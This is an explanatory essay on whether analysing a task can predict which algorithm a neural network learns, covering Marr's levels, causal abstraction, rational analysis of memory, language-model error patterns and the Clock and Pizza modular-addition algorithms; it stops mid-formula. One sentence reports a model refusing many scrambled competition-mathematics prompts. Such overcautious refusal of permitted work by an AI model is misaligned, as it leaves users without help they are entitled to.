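# Can analysing a task predict which algorithm a neural network will learn?

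## What a task analysis can and cannot specify

A task analysis is a study of what a task requires and what an ideal solution would look like, made without looking inside the system that performs the task. Artificial neural networks are an unusual test of such studies because nobody writes the procedure a network follows. Engineers choose a task, examples and a training method, and training produces a working procedure encoded in anything from a few dozen to many billions of numbers. The question is how far someone who has studied only the task can predict that procedure.

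Even a perfect description of a task's inputs and outputs can leave the choice of algorithm open. Sorting a list of numbers, for example, means returning them in ascending order, and many procedures do this. Bubble sort goes through the list swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeats this until no swaps are needed. Selection sort repeatedly finds the smallest remaining number and writes it down. If the numbers are small integers, one can also count how often each value occurs, then write each value that many times, in ascending order.

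Trained networks show the same variety. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports two rival procedures in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Only one of them keeps working as the lists grow longer. The training data also affect what forms inside a network, even when the function to be learned stays the same. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the typical gap between neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists, and how much that gap varied, determined which specialised components formed. And when a network is rewarded for producing a sorted list, as in *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model* (2025), it can take a roundabout route and still earn full reward.

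### Marr's levels of analysis

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. His book *Vision* (1982) distinguishes three levels of explanation for an information-processing system. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and the ideal solution to it. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps that reach or approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers how they are physically realised. Marr's example was a cash register, which the University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* summarises. The computational level is the theory of addition, including the rule that the order of the items does not affect the total. The algorithmic level is the procedure of adding the least significant digits first and carrying when a sum exceeds nine. The implementation level is the machine's wires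 and transistors.

In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976), using an earlier, four-level version of his framework, wrote that the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem and the available mechanisms. A task analysis works at the computational level, so by Marr's account it supplies only one of the two things that determine the algorithm.

Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) applied the scheme to artificial systems in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*. One of their cases is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games. Its computational-level goal is to choose actions that maximise the score. They place Q-learning, one of several known methods for estimating how much future reward an action will bring, at the algorithmic level, and the network architecture and software at the implementation level. However, Q-learning is the procedure that changes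 the network during training. Nobody wrote the separate procedure that the trained network uses to choose a move from the screen image.

The training objective of a language model is public knowledge even when little else about the model is. The model must predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes what follows from this. A system built to predict text should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant. When GPT-4, a model from 2023, was asked how many letters a list contained, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. The reasoning resembles rational analysis, a method in cognitive science that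 predicts behaviour by assuming that a mind is well adapted to its goals and environment. It correctly predicted a pattern of errors but did not specify the steps GPT-4 uses to count.

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) warn against inferring an algorithm from behaviour that fits an ideal solution. A person or network whose judgements agree with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence, need not apply that rule internally. Linguists disagree about the same kind of inference. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics, defends the expectation that language models and people will converge on similar mechanisms, while several of the critics insist that a match in behaviour does not justify conclusions about the algorithm.

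### Weights, seeds and inductive bias

A neural network consists of simple units joined by links, and each link has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its link, adds up the results and passes on a value that depends on the sum. The arrangement of units and links is called the architecture. Training runs examples through the network, measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights to reduce that error, usually many thousands of times. The rule for adjusting the weights is called the optimiser.

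The random seed sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed therefore share the task, data, architecture and optimiser. If they learn different algorithms, analysing those shared factors could not have established for certain which one a run would learn, only, at best, how likely each was.

Training examples never determine a single solution. Griffiths and colleagues illustrate this with a learner who hears that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and must guess another valid string. One learner offers "3,4 -> 5", treating the numbers as points on the number line, while another offers "3,4 -> 3" because it shares more characters with the example. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour one solution over others that fit the data equally well. A network's bias comes from its architecture, optimiser and starting weights,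 and earlier training can change it. Any prediction of which algorithm a network will learn therefore includes a prediction about its inductive bias, even if unstated.

A circuit is a part of a trained network that carries out an identifiable computation. In practice, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), it is a sparse set of components and connections that recovers most of the full network's performance on a task. Universality is the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks form similar representations and circuits. If this held strictly, a task analysis would at least have only one solution to predict.

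### Four things to predict

"Predicting what a network will learn" can mean at least four things, which differ greatly in difficulty.

| What one predicts | Example for a network that sorts | How one checks |
|---|---|---|
| The input-output function | It also sorts lists longer than those in training | Run it on new lists |
| The representation (how information lies in its internal activity) | The numbers lie in order along a line | Measure the activity |
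| The algorithm | It repeatedly picks out the smallest remaining number | Alter an intermediate quantity and watch the output |
| The layout in the weights | Certain units in the second layer hold that smallest number | Find those units and disable them |

A correct prediction in one row is only weak evidence that the prediction in the next row is correct. Bubble sort and selection sort could both run on numbers laid out along a line, so correctly predicting that layout would not be enough to predict which one a network learns.

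A reported success is more convincing if researchers made the prediction before anyone examined the network's internals. Task analyses are flexible enough that an investigator who already knows the mechanism can usually argue that it was the natural one. It also matters what the researchers assumed beyond the task, such as a particular architecture, amount of data or optimiser.

These additions can determine which algorithm a network learns. In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) point out that many architectures can approximate any function, so in principle a network could solve a task by any algorithm imaginable. They discuss the "twisted XOR", an example from Jarvis and colleagues. XOR returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The twisted version adds a third input that by itself separates the two classes of points, by a distance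 Δ. The correct labels are the same whether Δ is large or small, but the learned solution differs. When Δ is large, a small network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) uses two units to read the answer off the third input. When Δ is small, the network uses one unit for each of the four data points and solves the problem as a true XOR.

An analyst could have foreseen the switch, but only by assuming something about how networks learn. Jarvis and colleagues explain it as a race between two solutions that training acquires at different speeds. Whittington and Dorrell derive the same switch from the energy each solution uses, meaning the size of the activity and weights it needs. Architecture has equally large effects. On certain sequence-memory tasks, recurrent networks, which feed their own state back in at each step, learn to hold items in separate slots of activity, but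 with an added external memory they learn to keep track of a position instead.

### When a network implements an algorithm

A prediction about which algorithm a network will learn can be proved wrong only if we can test whether the network implements that algorithm. The most developed test is causal abstraction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains it with a puzzle from psychology. The input is two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. A natural algorithm computes two intermediate variables, B1 for whether the first pair matches and B2 for whether the second does, and then checks whether B1 equals B2.

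To test whether a network works this way, an experimenter first proposes which part of its activity holds B2. Suppose the network receives a matching first pair and a mismatched second pair, and correctly answers "no". The experimenter runs it separately on an input whose second pair does match, copies the proposed part of the activity, and pastes it into the original run. If the proposal is right, the network should now answer "yes", although its input still contains a mismatched second pair. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm would.

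The general condition is short. Let L be the network and H the algorithm, let i be an intervention on the network and ω(i) the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and let τ translate states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. Then H is an abstraction of L if

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

for every intervention in a chosen set. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and intervening on the algorithm.

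Whether a network matches an algorithm then depends on which translations one allows. In a network that had learned the matching puzzle, no group of individual units held B1 or B2. The variables appeared only after a rotation, which describes a layer's activity along new axes, each a weighted mixture of units. Most work in the field permits only linear translations like this one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without that limit, and under fairly mild assumptions, some translation will match any network to any algorithm for the task. The chief assumptions are that the network solves the task, loses no information about the input between layers and is large enough. In the paper's experiments, flexible translations reached perfect interchange accuracy even on language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all.

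Geiger and colleagues accept the proof. They agree that an unrestricted translation gives control over the network, and that in a minimal sense the network implements the algorithm. But they conclude that such a match explains little unless it also predicts what the network will do on inputs outside the test. If a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by computing B1 and B2, the same algorithm should carry over to arrows. If it does not, the original description was wrong or too broad. This standard is sensible for networks too, and it is stricter than requiring a high score on the swaps used to find the translation.

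### Several explanations for one network

Restricting the translation does not remove the problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, which made it small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways.

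They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. One candidate computes "A or B" and "not both", then requires both to hold. The other computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then accepts either. The search found 159 placements with perfect interchange accuracy, including placements of both algorithms. The two algorithms have different intermediate steps, but the standard tests could not distinguish between them as explanations of the same weights. Across many such networks, fewer than 2% had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm. Widening the layers from two units to five raised the median number of valid placements from 8 to 3,700.

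When an investigator predicts an algorithm from a task and finds a perfect match in a trained network, a competing algorithm might have matched equally well. The match supports the prediction only if plausible competitors failed the same search, with the same limits on translation. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once admitted fewer explanations, up to about four gates, which suggests that richer tasks leave less room for competing explanations. Toy networks may therefore exaggerate the problem, though Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask for a demonstration that it goes away at scale.

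Some of this ambiguity persists in real language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions, such as asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Overwriting twelve selected units with their values from the first-step question, which asks only for the country, often made the model prefer "France" to "Paris". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of twelve. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preference, two subsets with no units in common could each change it alone. Yavuz measured preference by the model's internal scores for the two answers, not by the text it wrote.

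Yavuz's result concerns the layout of a computation, and a difference in layout is poor evidence for a difference in algorithm, because different layouts can implement the same algorithm. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, varying only how common the copied tokens were. The circuits looked different for rare and common tokens, yet connections found with one kind of token worked for the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, the team also trained small networks on a task that required two separate rules, and the same methods detected two computations.

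### How much detail counts as the same algorithm

Whether two networks share an algorithm also depends on how finely the algorithm is described. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built networks by hand so that they knew which algorithm each one used. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Of the six algorithms they wrote, four sort the list and compare it with the expected sequence, and two look for duplicates by counting. For each algorithm they generated 100 networks with different weights and architectures, then scored pairs of algorithms by whether their networks could be distinguished by internal activity. A score near 1 means that they could not.

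Networks built on the same algorithm scored high when compared with each other. Networks built on different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and sorting networks compared with counting networks scored 0.01. An analyst who predicted only that the network would sort first would be right about all four sorting algorithms, but one who also predicted ascending order would be wrong about any that sort in descending order.

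Whether two networks share an algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. Any two networks that compute the same function share an algorithm if each is described as a single step from input to output. If the description includes every unit and weight, two runs from different seeds will almost never match. Useful predictions lie between these extremes, and anyone making one has to specify the level of detail. Much of the dispute over modular addition (arithmetic that wraps round, like hours on a clock) is about which level to use. Some researchers see two algorithms, the "Clock" and the "Pizza", while others see one algorithm in two arrangements of weights.

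## Human memory: predicting behaviour from the environment

Psychologists were trying to predict a system's behaviour from its task well before anyone could do so for large neural networks. John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, developed ACT*, a detailed theory of the mechanisms of thought. According to Reijula's *How could a rational analysis model explain?*, he came to doubt that the research methods of the time could uncover those mechanisms, partly because nobody had a clear account of what they were supposed to do. In *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990), he proposed starting with people's goals and surroundings instead.

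This was the origin of rational analysis, which Anderson set out in six steps:

1. State the goals of the mental system precisely.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which the system is adapted.
3. Assume as little as possible about its computational limits.
4. Derive the behaviour that would be optimal under steps 1 to 3.
5. Compare that behaviour with experimental results.
6. If the two disagree, revise the analysis and repeat.

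In *Is human cognition adaptive?*, Anderson (1991) applied rational analysis to memory, categorisation, causal inference and problem solving. He stressed that its predictions come from the statistics of the environment and not from any assumed structure of the mind. In Marr's terms, rational analysis works only at the computational level.

### The odds of needing a memory

Memory is one of the two cases that Anderson developed furthest. People hold far more memories than any moment calls for, and retrieving one takes effort, so an ideal memory would retrieve only what is likely to be useful. Schooler and Anderson (1993), in *Recency and Context*, turned this into a rule. If P is the probability that a person will need a given memory now, the need odds are O_n = P/(1 − P). A one-in-five chance, for example, gives odds of 0.25. Retrieval is worthwhile when

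O_n > cost of retrieval / benefit of retrieval.

With a perfect estimate of the odds, recall would be all or nothing: certain above the threshold and absent below it. Anderson assumed that the estimate is noisy, which gives a gradual relation instead:

O_r = (benefit/cost × O_n)^(1/s)

Here O_r is the odds of recall, and s depends on how noisy the estimate is.

The need odds are the product of two factors, the item's history and the present context. The history factor depends on how often, how recently and at what intervals the person has used the item. The context factor is the product of the ratios P(i|q)/P(i) for each cue q in the context. Each ratio measures how much more likely item i is when the cue is present. In a sample of newspaper headlines, the word "AIDS" appeared in 1.8% of all headlines but in 75% of those containing "virus", a ratio of about 41.

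Anderson's original model of the environment rested on plausible assumptions. *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (Anderson and Schooler, 1991) instead measured the environment, using three records of everyday demands on memory: words in *New York Times* headlines, words that parents spoke to children, and the senders of Anderson's email. A word in a headline makes a demand on memory because the reader has to recall what it refers to. In all three records, the chance that an item would appear again rose with how often it had appeared before and fell with the time since its last appearance. Human recall depends on frequency and recency in the same way.

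The fall over time followed a power function. If t is the number of days since a word last appeared, and A and d are constants, then

O_n = A · t^(−d), or equivalently log O_n = log A − d · log t.

The second form is a straight line on logarithmic scales. A power function drops quickly at first and then ever more slowly. If d were 1, the odds would halve between day 1 and day 2, but halving again from day 50 would take another 50 days. For the headlines, a straight line accounted for 99% of the variation. Schooler and Anderson compared this with an experiment by Squire (1989), in which people judged whether named television shows had really aired. People did worse the longer ago a show had been cancelled, up to 15 years, and a power function accounted for 97% of the variation.

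Memory researchers already knew the shape of this curve, and Wickelgren had proposed a power function for it in 1975. The new prediction from Anderson's theory was about newspapers, parents' speech and email, and later evidence confirmed it.

Schooler and Anderson also tested a prediction about people. If need odds are history multiplied by context, a strong cue should raise them by the same factor whatever the delay, so the forgetting curves for strong and weak cues should be parallel on logarithmic scales. The corresponding curves for the headlines and the speech to children were roughly parallel. In the experiments, people read headlines and later had to complete a word from its first two letters, after seeing a cue word with a strong or weak association to the answer. Contrary to the prediction, they forgot more slowly when the cue was strong, with a slope of −0.12 for strong cues and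 −0.22 for weak ones. That difference was only marginally significant, but a fourth experiment with other materials found a clearer one. Even so, need odds calculated from the *New York Times* accounted for 94% of the variation in recall across the conditions of the first three experiments.

The rational analysis does not show how the brain produces the curve. A memory might fade by itself, or stay intact but become harder to find as newer memories form, and either process could produce the same rate of forgetting. Anderson later used the need-odds calculation to set how active each memory is in ACT-R, the successor to ACT*. That was a modelling decision, since the rational analysis is equally compatible with other mechanisms.

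### Just-so stories

Herbert Simon objected in 1989 that a theorist who is free to choose the environment can choose one in which the observed behaviour is optimal. In 2012, Bowers and Davis raised the same objection to the wider family of models that treat thought as Bayesian inference. They called these models "just-so stories", after Kipling's fanciful tales of how animals got their features.

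A card puzzle that Reijula discusses shows why the objection is serious. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must say which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The logical answer is the vowel and the odd number, but fewer than 10% of people give it, and most choose the vowel and the even number. Oaksford and Chater (1994) argued that, if both properties are rare, the popular choice is optimal for someone who wants to learn as much as possible about whether they are related. Their model fits the data very well when the properties have frequencies of 22% and 27%. But they did not measure these frequencies in any environment, and instead defended them with general arguments, for instance that the categories of language are narrow, so most things fall outside any given one.

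Memory researchers have a good answer to this objection, because Anderson and Schooler did measure the environment. In 2023, Anderson and several colleagues used much larger records from Twitter and Reddit, which led them to change the model and make precise predictions for new experiments.

Other critics, including Jones and Love (2011), question the assumption that behaviour is optimal. Natural selection only requires an organism to do better than its competitors, not as well as possible. Defenders of rational analysis point out that economists and biologists routinely assume optimality. Reijula finds the comparison weak, because those fields mostly make claims about populations, not individual minds. He would be more convinced by models that predicted how behaviour changes across environments, but few modellers have tried this. He concludes that, without such tests, many rational analyses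 explain what would be best to do in an environment, not what people actually do. Such tests are much easier with neural networks, because researchers can retrain a network on altered data and see what changes.

### Adding the cost of computation

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, extended Anderson's method so that it could predict mental procedures as well as behaviour. The analyst still begins with the problem and its ideal solution, but then specifies which operations the mind can carry out and what each one costs. The predicted procedure is the one with the best balance of results and costs:

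h* = the procedure h in H that maximises E[u(result)] − E[cost]

H is the set of procedures the brain can execute, u is the value of the outcome, and E is an average over what might happen. The cost is the time and mental resources used, measured by what else the person could have done with them. Suppose someone who hopes to win at least $5 has to choose one of seven gambles, and the second one they study pays between $5.50 and $9.75. If studying the other five would add 50 cents to the expected winnings but take effort worth a dollar, the best procedure is to stop at the second. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution and learning have mostly done this calculation already, so people don't need to do it in their heads.

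A more exact case is deciding from noisy evidence, such as judging whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right. One procedure keeps a running total of the evidence for one answer minus the evidence for the other, and stops when the total reaches a threshold. Bogacz and colleagues (2006) showed that this procedure reaches any required accuracy as fast as possible, and they derived the threshold that earns the most reward per second. Their analysis therefore predicts an algorithm, including the quantity it tracks and the rule for stopping. Holmes and Cohen (2014) found that people gathered more evidence before deciding than the ideal procedure would.

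The method can predict algorithms only because the analyst has built assumptions about the machinery into H and the costs. For sorting, it might predict counting for a machine that can easily keep a tally for every value, and swapping neighbours for one that can hold only two numbers at a time. The just-so objection also applies in a new form, because the final step lets the analyst revise the assumed costs when the predictions fail. Lieder and Griffiths present the approach as a way of generating precise hypotheses, and write that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

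### Predicting the errors of language models

The first two steps of a rational analysis take much less guesswork with a language model, because engineers chose its goal and trained it on text that others can at least sample. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) applied Anderson's scheme directly. The goal was next-word prediction (autoregression), the environment was Internet text, and the computational limits were those of a transformer. From this they predicted that models would do better when the answer was probable, as already seen in GPT-4's letter counting. They also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, and somewhat better when the input was probable.

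The prediction about answers follows from Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

In a task with exactly one right answer, the first term alone should determine the output, because it is zero for every wrong output. But a trained network will not have learned that term perfectly, so it will treat several outputs as possible, and P(output), the general probability of the text, will make it more likely to produce the more ordinary ones.

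The main test was a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common online because forum users hide spoilers with it, while other shifts are mostly rare. The improbable sentences were scrambled strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The results for GPT-4, then among the strongest models, included these:

| Task | More probable case | Less probable case |
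|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | 51% (probable answer) | 13% (improbable answer) |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% (probable answer) | 53% (improbable answer) |
| Translate into Pig Latin, a word game | 42% (common version) | 23% (rare version) |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | 21% (probable input) | 11% (improbable input) |

The mistakes were often fluent. When the correct decoding of a message with a shift of 12 was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and again found the effects of probability.

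These predictions were derived from the training task and then tested on eleven tasks. They concerned which cases would be harder, not how a model decodes a cipher, but the results do narrow the possible methods. Moving each letter back works equally well for any message and any shift, so GPT-4 cannot have been doing this reliably. It might have shifted letters unreliably and then repaired the result into likely words, or recalled the encoded forms of common words from its training data. McCoy and colleagues explicitly do not claim that a model computes the two terms of Bayes' rule.

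### Reasoning models

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the GPT-4 tests on a newer model, OpenAI's o1, which had been trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. It was much more accurate than GPT-4 but still did better when the answer was more probable, decoding 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable. The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared, with o1 forming acronyms correctly from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, against 100% for first letters. A gap reappeared when the team made the tasks harder, and o1 also wrote much longer reasoning for some of the rare versions.

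McCoy and colleagues consider this consistent with their approach, since o1 was probably trained on both next-word prediction and reasoning. Before the test, however, they could give reasons to expect the probability effects to fade and reasons to expect them to persist. Knowing both training objectives did not tell them how much each would matter.

Later models have closed more of the gap between common and rare ciphers. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested o3-mini, a successor to o1, on all 25 possible shifts. At its highest reasoning setting and with a simple prompt, it decoded 615 of 625 words (98.4%), so rare shifts can hardly have been much of an obstacle. However, every answer was a common string of letters, so the test did not cover improbable answers. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambled the text of competition mathematics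 problems in 13 ways and told the models how to unscramble it. GPT-5.4 lost only 3% in accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while two smaller open models lost about half. Claude 4.6 Opus also lost about half, but mainly because it refused many of the prompts.

Extra reasoning reduces the advantage of plausible sentences in some models but not in others. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) compares models' accuracy on questions about plausible and implausible sentences. On hard questions about complex sentences, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 18.0% to 58.8% for plausible sentences and from 15.6% to 60.8% for implausible ones, which removed the advantage of plausibility. Gemini and DeepSeek improved more on the plausible sentences.

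Models with the same basic training objective can also differ in which answers they treat as probable. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) gave small models random letters and asked which cipher shift had produced them. No answer was better than any other, but every model clearly favoured some shifts. Gemma 3 4B strongly preferred a single shift, possibly because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of 3. Llama 3.2 3B spread its preferences more widely and gave more weight to large shifts. An analyst could not have predicted these preferences knowing only that both models had learned to predict text.

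## Modular addition: the algorithms found in trained networks

In networks much smaller than GPT-4, researchers can often work out the algorithm by examining the weights. A standard test case is modular addition:

c = (a + b) mod p

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers, a and b, and keeping the remainder after division by p. On a twelve-hour clock p is 12, so 10 + 3 gives 1. Both a and b run from 0 to p − 1, so there are p² possible questions. Researchers train a network on some of them and test it on the rest.

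The network usually receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 4 comes between 3 and 5. During training it learns an embedding for each symbol, which is a list of values that represents the symbol. It computes a score for every possible answer and outputs the one with the highest score.

### The Clock algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on 30% of the questions for p = 113. The networks memorised their training examples early but began to answer unseen questions correctly only much later, a pattern called grokking. Nanda and colleagues then worked out the algorithm one of these networks had learned, which later papers call the Clock.

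The Clock places the numbers on a circle. Let k be the frequency, which is the number of times the integers wrap round the circle, and let w = 2πk/p. The number a then sits at angle wa, with coordinates (cos(wa), sin(wa)). When p is 12 and the frequency is 1, this is an ordinary clock face. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Turn a and b into points on the circle, at angles wa and wb.
2. Add the two angles, using the trigonometric identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
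3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct answer.
4. Do the same at several frequencies and add up the scores.

For 10 + 3 on the clock face, the angles are 300° and 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same position as 30°, the angle for 1. The answer 1 therefore scores 1, and its neighbours 0 and 2 score cos(30°), or 0.87. With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours are much closer, and at frequency 1 the nearest wrong answer would score 0.998. The fourth step solves this problem by combining the scores from different circles. Numbers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on another, so the combined score has a single clear peak.

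The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in its scores. Removing any of these frequencies from the scores made the predictions much worse, while removing any other frequency did not. When they kept only the parts of the hidden units' activity that matched cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the five frequencies, the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fell by 77%.

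This is unusually good evidence about an algorithm, but Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm by examining a trained network rather than by predicting it from the task. They describe the periodic patterns that led them to it as surprising.

### The Pizza algorithm

The second step of the Clock requires multiplication, because each term in the identities is a function of a times a function of b. A transformer can multiply using attention, which combines information from different positions in the input, in proportions that themselves depend on the input.

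*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. Model A had constant attention, which adds information from the two inputs in fixed proportions, while Model B had standard attention. Both learned to answer every question correctly and both represented the numbers as points on circles, but Model A did not add the angles of those points.

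Model A instead took the average of the two points. The midpoint between the points for a and b is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The second part of this expression is a direction that depends only on a + b. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the regions closest to each line look like slices of a pizza. The direction's angle is half of w(a + b), so the network still has to double it. It can do this approximately because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Networks like these can easily compute absolute values because their hidden units apply ReLU, a function that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The outputs of two such units, one receiving x and the other −x, add up to |x|.

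The resulting score for each answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between a and b. For 10 + 3 on the clock face, the midpoint lies at an angle of 15°, and doubling it gives 30°, the correct position. But the factor is |cos(105°)|, or 0.26, so the correct answer scores only 0.26 and its neighbours 0.22. A small error elsewhere in the network could change the result. For 3 + 9, the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The factor is then zero, and all twelve answers score zero.

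A network that uses the Pizza therefore needs several circles. If p is an odd number such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite on any circle, and numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on the others. Model A's three main circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 26, the factors for these circles are 0.03, 0.53 and 0.34, so the second and third circles compensate for the small factor on the first.

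Zhong and colleagues also found three extra circles in Model A, for which the factor is −cos(w(a − b)). This factor is largest when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, so on a clock face the correct answer to 3 + 9 would get the full score of 1. The extra circles mattered more early in training, and removing them from the finished network reduced accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%.

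### How Zhong and colleagues distinguished the two

Gradient symmetricity, one of two measures that separate the Clock from the Pizza, compares how the scores respond to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the responses should be the same and the measure should be close to 100%. It was 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B.

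Distance irrelevance measures how little the score of the correct answer depends on a − b. It is the typical spread of that score among pairs with the same difference, divided by its spread among all pairs. A value near 0 means that a − b explains almost all of the variation in the score, as expected from the Pizza's extra factor. Model A had a value of 0.17 and Model B had 0.85.

A third test removed all but one circle from the embeddings. Model A then answered only 32.8% of questions correctly, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b. Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in Model A's remaining scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

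Zhong and colleagues then trained many transformers between these two extremes, mixing constant and standard attention in proportions set by an "attention rate" from 0 (fully constant) to 1 (fully standard). Most networks with circular embeddings learned the Pizza at low rates and the Clock at high rates, with a clear switch in between. Zhong and colleagues call this switch an algorithmic phase transition, because the algorithm changes while accuracy stays at 100%.

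The switch came at a higher attention rate in wider networks (those with longer embeddings). Zhong and colleagues suggest that the extra width helps the ordinary layers more than it helps attention. From this trend, they predicted that a wide enough network would learn the Pizza even with standard attention, and after several tries they found one that did, at a width of 1,024. They based this prediction on the behaviour of other trained networks, not on the task, which was the same throughout. The need for several tries also suggests that the seed affected the outcome.

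How a network receives its two inputs also affects what it learns. Zhong and colleagues trained simpler networks without attention, some of which added the two embeddings and some of which concatenated them (joined them end to end into one longer list). The concatenating networks had very high distance irrelevance and were less likely than the adding networks to have circular embeddings.

### Networks without circular embeddings

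The Clock and the Pizza both start from embeddings arranged in circles, but most of Zhong's transformers did not meet the criterion for circularity. Among the fully accurate networks, 34.31% of those with one layer counted as circular, compared with 9.95% of those with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four. Some of the other embeddings looked like a line, and some like a looping curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for future work.

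Other researchers often treat the circle as the normal result. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls it "a robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition and lists *The Clock and the Pizza* among its examples. This description fits the individual networks that these studies analysed in detail, but circular networks were a minority by Zhong's criterion.

### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

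*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that all these networks use the same algorithm at a more abstract level of description. Its description is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a problem in modular arithmetic into smaller ones. Suppose p is 91, which is 7 × 13. If the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. If it leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10.

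A task analyst might well predict that networks would use this method whenever p has suitable factors, and McCracken and colleagues started from that hypothesis. Their early results seemed to support it, but networks often learned only one frequency that matched a factor of p, alongside others that matched none. Across 100,000 training runs with p = 91, all frequencies were about equally common, as they were for the prime 89. With p = 66, the networks did prefer frequencies that matched factors, so the hypothesis was not entirely wrong, but it could not explain how networks solve the task when p is prime.

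The revised hypothesis replaces exact remainders with approximate ones. For example, when p is 59, the wave of a hidden unit with frequency 15 repeats about every 3.93 numbers. If the unit's activity peaks at 20, it is also very active at 16 and 24, and slightly less so at 12 and 28. McCracken and colleagues call such a group of numbers an approximate coset. Units with different frequencies narrow the answer down to different approximate cosets, and the correct answer stands out because it belongs to all of them. A handful of frequencies is enough, and the number required grows only slowly with p.

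On this account, the input to a typical hidden unit, before ReLU, is

cos(2πfa/p + φ₁) + cos(2πfb/p + φ₂),

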